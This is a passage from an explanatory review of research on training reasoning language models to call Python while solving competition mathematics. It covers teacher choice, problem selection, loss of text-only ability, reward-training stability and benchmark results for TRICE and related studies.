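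The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the 4-billion-parameter model on 16,000 trajectories from each teacher. On BeyondAIME, the model taught by gpt-oss averaged 29.3 tool calls and 37,200 tokens per solution. The model taught by MiniMax averaged 1.2 calls and 68,300 tokens, and was less accurate. The limit was about 80,000 tokens, so many of its solutions were probably cut off. The researchers think a small model can write short programs more reliably and use each result sooner. But the teachers' prose also differs, so this is better evidence for choosing gpt-oss as the teacher than for short programs in general.

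The choice of problems also mattered. The researchers kept only problems on which the teacher was substantially more accurate with Python than without it. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a stricter version of this test to single points within a solution. Its researchers took failed attempts by a small Qwen3 model and continued each from the same point, four times with outside information and four times without. They kept a case only if at least three of the assisted continuations succeeded and none of the unassisted ones did, which left 95 examples from 800 problems.

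The next table gives the smaller TRICE model's results with successive versions of the training data. HMMT is a competition run by students at Harvard and MIT.

| Training data | HMMT 2025, with Python | BeyondAIME, with Python | BeyondAIME, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 50.3 | 54.3 |
| Tool trajectories, random problems | 69.6 | 52.3 | – |
| Tool trajectories, selected problems | 75.0 | 53.5 | 34.1 |
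| Selected, plus text-only solutions | 78.3 | 53.0 | 49.0 |
| The same, none over 16,000 tokens | 82.5 | 53.3 | – |

Selecting the training problems added 5.4 points on HMMT but only 1.2 on BeyondAIME. The HMMT set is so small that 5.4 points is fewer than two problems. The starting model scored 68.8% on HMMT without Python, so training on random problems did little more than recover the accuracy lost when the model was offered Python. On BeyondAIME, no version with Python beat the starting model without it.

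### Losing the ability to work without tools

Training only on tool trajectories seriously hurt the model's performance without Python. When the researchers removed the tool, accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of solutions reached the token limit, compared with none before.

In one of those solutions, the model had to find the smallest positive integer that is not a sum of 7,263 terms, each a power of 2 with a plus or minus sign. It tried four terms first and wrote a Python program, although it had no interpreter. It then made up an output showing that four terms can produce every number up to 30 but not 31. In fact 31 = 16 + 8 + 8 − 1, and the first number that four terms cannot produce is 171. The model took the invented result as evidence for a false rule, "confirmed" the rule with another invented output, and continued this way for several more cases. Eventually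 it repeated a meaningless line of code more than 1,500 times, until it ran out of tokens.

MathCoder guessed the outputs of its programs only because the test required it. The model here wrote programs even though it could have reasoned in prose, as it did before fine-tuning.

Mixing text-only solutions into the training data brought accuracy without Python back to 49.0% and barely reduced accuracy with Python. The share of unfinished solutions fell to 19%. If every unfinished solution counts as wrong, the model was right in about 61% of the solutions it finished, both before and after the mixing. The finished solutions probably belong to easier problems, but most of the lost accuracy seems to have come from getting stuck rather than from worse mathematics.

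*Nemotron-Math* (Du, Toshniwal and colleagues, 2025) had used such a mixture on a far larger scale. Its collection, from which TRICE took its problems, contains 7.5 million solutions to 347,000 problems. gpt-oss-120b wrote the solutions at three levels of reasoning effort, using Python in about half of them. Fine-tuning an earlier Qwen3-30B on the whole collection improved the model's performance without tools as well.

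| Qwen3-30B-A3B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, no Python | 81.3 | 71.7 | 57.3 |
| After fine-tuning, no Python | 88.1 | 84.8 | 71.4 |
| After fine-tuning, with Python | 94.7 | 96.0 | 80.8 |

A model can therefore learn to use tools without losing text-only ability. But Du and colleagues started from a weaker model, which had more to learn from the teacher's prose. The 30-billion-parameter model behind TRICE already solved 88.8% of AIME 2025 problems in text alone, more than Du and colleagues' model did after fine-tuning.

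### The best score and the best starting point

Fine-tuning was the first stage of TRICE, and the researchers had to decide when to switch from it to training by reward. They describe three phases, which they call form, substance and noise.

In the first phase, the model soon learns to call Python often, but accuracy falls and more solutions hit the token limit. While counting the regions into which ten planes divide space, one early version called a function that its environment didn't recognise and got an error. It kept reimporting the library and repeating the same call, making more than 80 calls. In the second phase, the number of calls levels off and the results begin to help, so accuracy rises both on the first attempt and within eight attempts. In the third phase, the model starts to copy incidental features of the teacher's solutions, such as their length, and accuracy stalls or declines.

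The researchers began reward training of the larger model from versions saved after 1, 8 and 16 passes over the data, one from each phase. Only the 8-pass version trained stably. The 1-pass version's failure is understandable, since it had few good solutions to reinforce. The 16-pass version's failure is more surprising, because its first-attempt accuracy was higher than the 8-pass version's.

Their explanation involves the ratio of new to old token probabilities used in reward training. One piece of software writes the solutions and another computes the updates, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. If the first gives a token a probability of 0.002 and the second gives it 0.001, the ratio is 0.5 before the model has changed. This mismatch was about five times as large for the third version as for the second. The researchers think the third had absorbed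 too much of the teacher's noise and become prone to writing very improbable tokens, especially after outputs from Python, which it hadn't written. That is plausible, but runs from three saved versions can't show that the mismatch caused the collapse.

Two further measures kept training stable. The researchers updated the model only once for each batch of solutions, because splitting a batch into four updates also led to collapse. The larger model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, so they made the training software reuse the subnetworks chosen when the solution was written. The reward depended only on the answer, with no bonus for using tools. To make tools worth using, the researchers relied on 4,325 very hard problems, each presented both with and without Python.

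*ASTER* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to judge fine-tuning by its immediate score. The researchers started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, which solved 72.7% of AIME 2025 in text under their shorter token limit. Fine-tuning on tool trajectories lowered its accuracy to 54.6%, and reward training then raised it to 85.0%.

### Results with and without tools

TRICE's developers tested the finished models both ways, usually with eight attempts per problem. IMO-AnswerBench contains olympiad problems with short answers, and APEX is a small set of exceptionally hard problems.

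| Test | 4B before, text only | TRICE-4B, text only | TRICE-4B, with Python | 30B before, text only | TRICE-30B, text only | TRICE-30B, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 82.5 | 79.2 | 96.7 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 86.7 | 75.6 | 81.7 | 92.5 |
| BeyondAIME | 54.3 | 58.5 | 71.3 | 65.9 | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 57.0 | 61.0 | 68.9 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 80.3 |
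| APEX 2025 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

The 99.2% on AIME 2025 is 238 correct attempts out of 240, which matches the teacher's score. Better models could hardly score higher, so BeyondAIME is more informative. The larger model gained 16.6 points there. About 5 of them came from training, since they remain when the model works in text, and the other 11.5 appear only when it can run code. The smaller model had also regained the text-only ability it lost in fine-tuning, except for a small drop on AIME 2025.

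Earlier attempts with thinking models had gained much less from tools. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the stitched examples that Yu and colleagues later criticised, then trained them by reward. The model they built from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a thinking model, scored 67.0% on AIME 2024 and 49.3% on AIME 2025. A text-only version with its own fine-tuning and reward stages scored 40.0% and 36.7%, despite more than twice as many reward-training steps.

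After training with the same method, a thinking model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 72.5% and 54.3%. Feng and colleagues call this a further improvement, but they don't report the model's score before training. Li and colleagues report that before this training, it scored 72.9% and 59.0% without tools. They allowed longer solutions, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives no sign that ReTool improved a model that could already reason at length.

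Li and colleagues' small models show a similar pattern. After reward training with Python, their two 1.5-billion-parameter models averaged 58.3% and 56.4% over five tests. DeepScaleR, a model of the same size trained by reward without tools, averaged 56.3%. TRICE's larger gain from tools may come partly from its data and its careful choice of a starting point, but TRICE also used stronger models, harder tests and up to 128 tool calls per solution, compared with 15 for *CoRT*.

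TRICE's reward training used only mathematics problems, but its developers also report gains in science and programming.

| Test | Content | Qwen3-4B → TRICE-4B | Qwen3-30B → TRICE-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 27.5 → 42.0 | 44.9 → 53.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 64.4 → 68.8 | 71.2 → 75.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Writing code | 51.4 → 55.6 | 61.5 → 73.2 |

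The Qwen3 models in this comparison had no tools. If TRICE had Python, as the researchers' explanation about interleaved reasoning implies, its gains reflect both training and access to an interpreter. Some skill must still have carried over, since giving the untrained models an interpreter had made them worse on BeyondAIME. Measuring transfer fairly would require TRICE's scores on these tests without Python.

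### How many calls the examples should contain

*ASTER* supports the preference for trajectories with many tool calls. Zhang and colleagues grouped their examples by number of calls, fine-tuned a copy of the model on each group, and gave every copy the same reward training. The copy fine-tuned on the 4,000 examples with at least nine calls scored highest on AIME 2025, ahead of the one fine-tuned on the full set of 45,000. The copy fine-tuned on the 22,000 examples with at most one call scored lowest. Harder problems tend to need more calls, so the groups may also have differed in difficulty.

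A later study seems to support the opposite conclusion. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, which works from images as well as text, to zoom in on images and run code. They prepared three training sets of equal size, with one tool call per trajectory in the first, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. After identical reward training, the model trained on the first set used a tool on 75% of test questions, the second model on 21%, and the third on 5%. Their accuracy was nearly the same, between 66.2% and 67.7%.

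Hu and colleagues explain how this can happen with an idealised model of reward training. Let I be the share of attempts that use a tool, C the accuracy of those attempts, and D the accuracy of the rest. Then I changes at the rate

dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D).

Tool use grows only if attempts with a tool succeed more often than attempts without one. If half of the attempts use a tool, and 40% of those succeed compared with 60% of the others, the growth rate is 0.25 × (−0.2) = −0.05, so tool use declines. This formula may also explain why a thinking model needs examples before reward training. If the model calls Python in one attempt out of a thousand, I(1 − I), where I is the share of attempts that use a tool, is about 0.001. Tool use then grows about 250 times more slowly than if half of the attempts used Python, even when the tool helps. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a model given reward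 training without any examples made very few calls.

The three training sets in *PRIOR* also had similar total lengths, so more calls left less room for reasoning before each one. Reasoning before a call averaged 623 tokens in the first set and 161 in the third. To test whether this mattered, Hu and colleagues deleted about half of the reasoning before each call in trajectories with many calls, leaving everything else unchanged. Accuracy after reward training fell from 67.9% to 65.9%, even though they trained for twice as many passes to make up for the missing text.

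This largely reconciles the results. The TRICE student that made 29.3 calls wrote 37,200 tokens per solution, or nearly 1,300 for each call, so it still reasoned at length despite calling the tool often. *PRIOR*, by contrast, used a model that had not learned to reason at length, and its tasks often involved reading a chart or diagram.

Frequent calls may also disrupt a model's reasoning. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined solutions by Qwen3-8B in which every piece of code ran as soon as the model had written it. In 5.0% of them, an unexpected output interrupted the reasoning and led to invented results and a wrong answer. When the model could write several pieces and decide when to run them, the share fell to 0.7%. But Wang and colleagues had switched off the model's long reasoning, so the figures may differ for a thinking model.
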